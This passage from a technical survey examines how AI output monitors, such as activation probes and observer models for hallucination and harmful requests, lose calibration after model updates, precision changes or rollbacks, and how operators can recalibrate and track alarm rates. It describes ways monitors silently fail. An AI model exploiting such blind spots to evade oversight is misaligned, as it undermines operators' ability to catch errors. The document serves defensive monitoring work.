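Updating the model changes its hidden states even if the topics stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the method. In a smaller check, probes that read the response lost more AUROC than probes that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), which is a bad sign for hallucination monitors because they also read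 the response.

The old threshold can stop working even when AUROC is stable. Suppose an update raises every score by half a standard deviation. AUROC doesn't change because the ranking stays the same, but a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 12.6% if scores on clean responses are normally distributed.

A separate observer model avoids part of this problem because its weights don't change when the operator updates the model that writes the text. It is still sensitive to its own settings. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their observers at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02–0.16. At the default threshold, their probe's F1 score was 0.76 over all six generating models but about 0.40 for the two that hallucinate in roughly 10% of responses. They advise operators whose models hallucinate at a different rate from those in RAGTruth to set their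 own threshold.

The monitor can also invalidate its own calibration by changing the text. This doesn't affect the first alarm in a response, because the model would have written everything before it anyway. If the system then rolls back and rewrites a passage, the monitor reads a kind of text that was absent from the calibration sample, and its later alarms have no guarantee. Gao makes a similar point about agents. The audit let all ten attempts run, so its rates don't apply to a system that stops at the first alarm. Such a system would need its own calibration. Xie notes that users adapt their prompts to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops, so exchangeability is hard to justify for a deployed system.

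### Recalibrating and watching the alarm rate

The direct remedy is to recalibrate on fresh clean responses whenever something changes. A few hundred labelled responses from the new topic or model would usually be enough to set a threshold. If the probe no longer works well, it may need repair first. Duan tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though success only required recovering half of the lost AUROC. The old threshold would still need checking.

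The labels may be hard to get. If the system withholds every flagged response, nobody finds out which alarms were false. Unless the operator lets a random sample of flagged responses finish and has someone check them, the false-alarm rate can drift without anyone noticing.

Xie recommends *online conformal* methods, which keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive. In a simple version with a 5% target, the system raises the threshold by 0.95 of a small step after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.05 of a step after each clean response that sets off no alarm. The two adjustments cancel when one clean response in 20 sets off an alarm. This controls the average false-alarm rate over the long run even if the topics change, but the rate can be far off target for a while after a sudden change.

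An operator can also monitor the alarm rate, which needs no labels. In the example with an ARL of 2,300, about 14 responses in 100 set off an alarm. If false alarms became twice as common, that would rise to about 18. A CUSUM on the alarm rate, set to give one false warning per 10,000 responses, would take around 1,500 responses to detect the rise. If every response were labelled, detection would take about 700 responses, including the roughly 450 clean ones given earlier. Without labels, the operator also can't tell whether false alarms or hallucinations have increased, so someone would still have to check a sample. Xie suggests that until then the operator may need to suspend the old guarantee and rebuild it from new data.

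### When an alarm only triggers a check

Exceeding the promised false-alarm rate matters less if a false alarm does little harm. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could send the response to a stronger verifier instead of ending generation, and Gao accepts that a probe that takes little compute could be useful as the first stage of such a system.

In the earlier example of 100 responses, a monitor that catches 21 of the 35 hallucinations and raises false alarms on 20% of clean responses, as promised, sends 34 responses to the verifier. If its real false-alarm rate is 40%, it sends 47. The slowest of Rathmayr and colleagues' observers takes about 0.2 seconds per response, so the 13 extra checks use less than three seconds of computing time. If each alarm ended the response instead, the higher false-alarm rate would cut off 13 more clean responses.

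But a second stage can only remove false alarms. It cannot catch the 14 hallucinations in this example that never reach the verifier. A limit on misses is therefore more useful in such a system, and Schirmer and colleagues can provide one by calibrating on wrong responses instead of right ones. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator could do the same if its two hypotheses were swapped. The same sample sizes apply, so a 5% limit on misses with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent hallucinated responses, which are harder to collect when the model rarely hallucinates.

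Schirmer and colleagues tested this on MATH solutions, and misses stayed within the limit. But at strict limits the monitor raised many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose solutions were mostly right. If the monitor flags most responses, it has little advantage over running the verifier on all of them.
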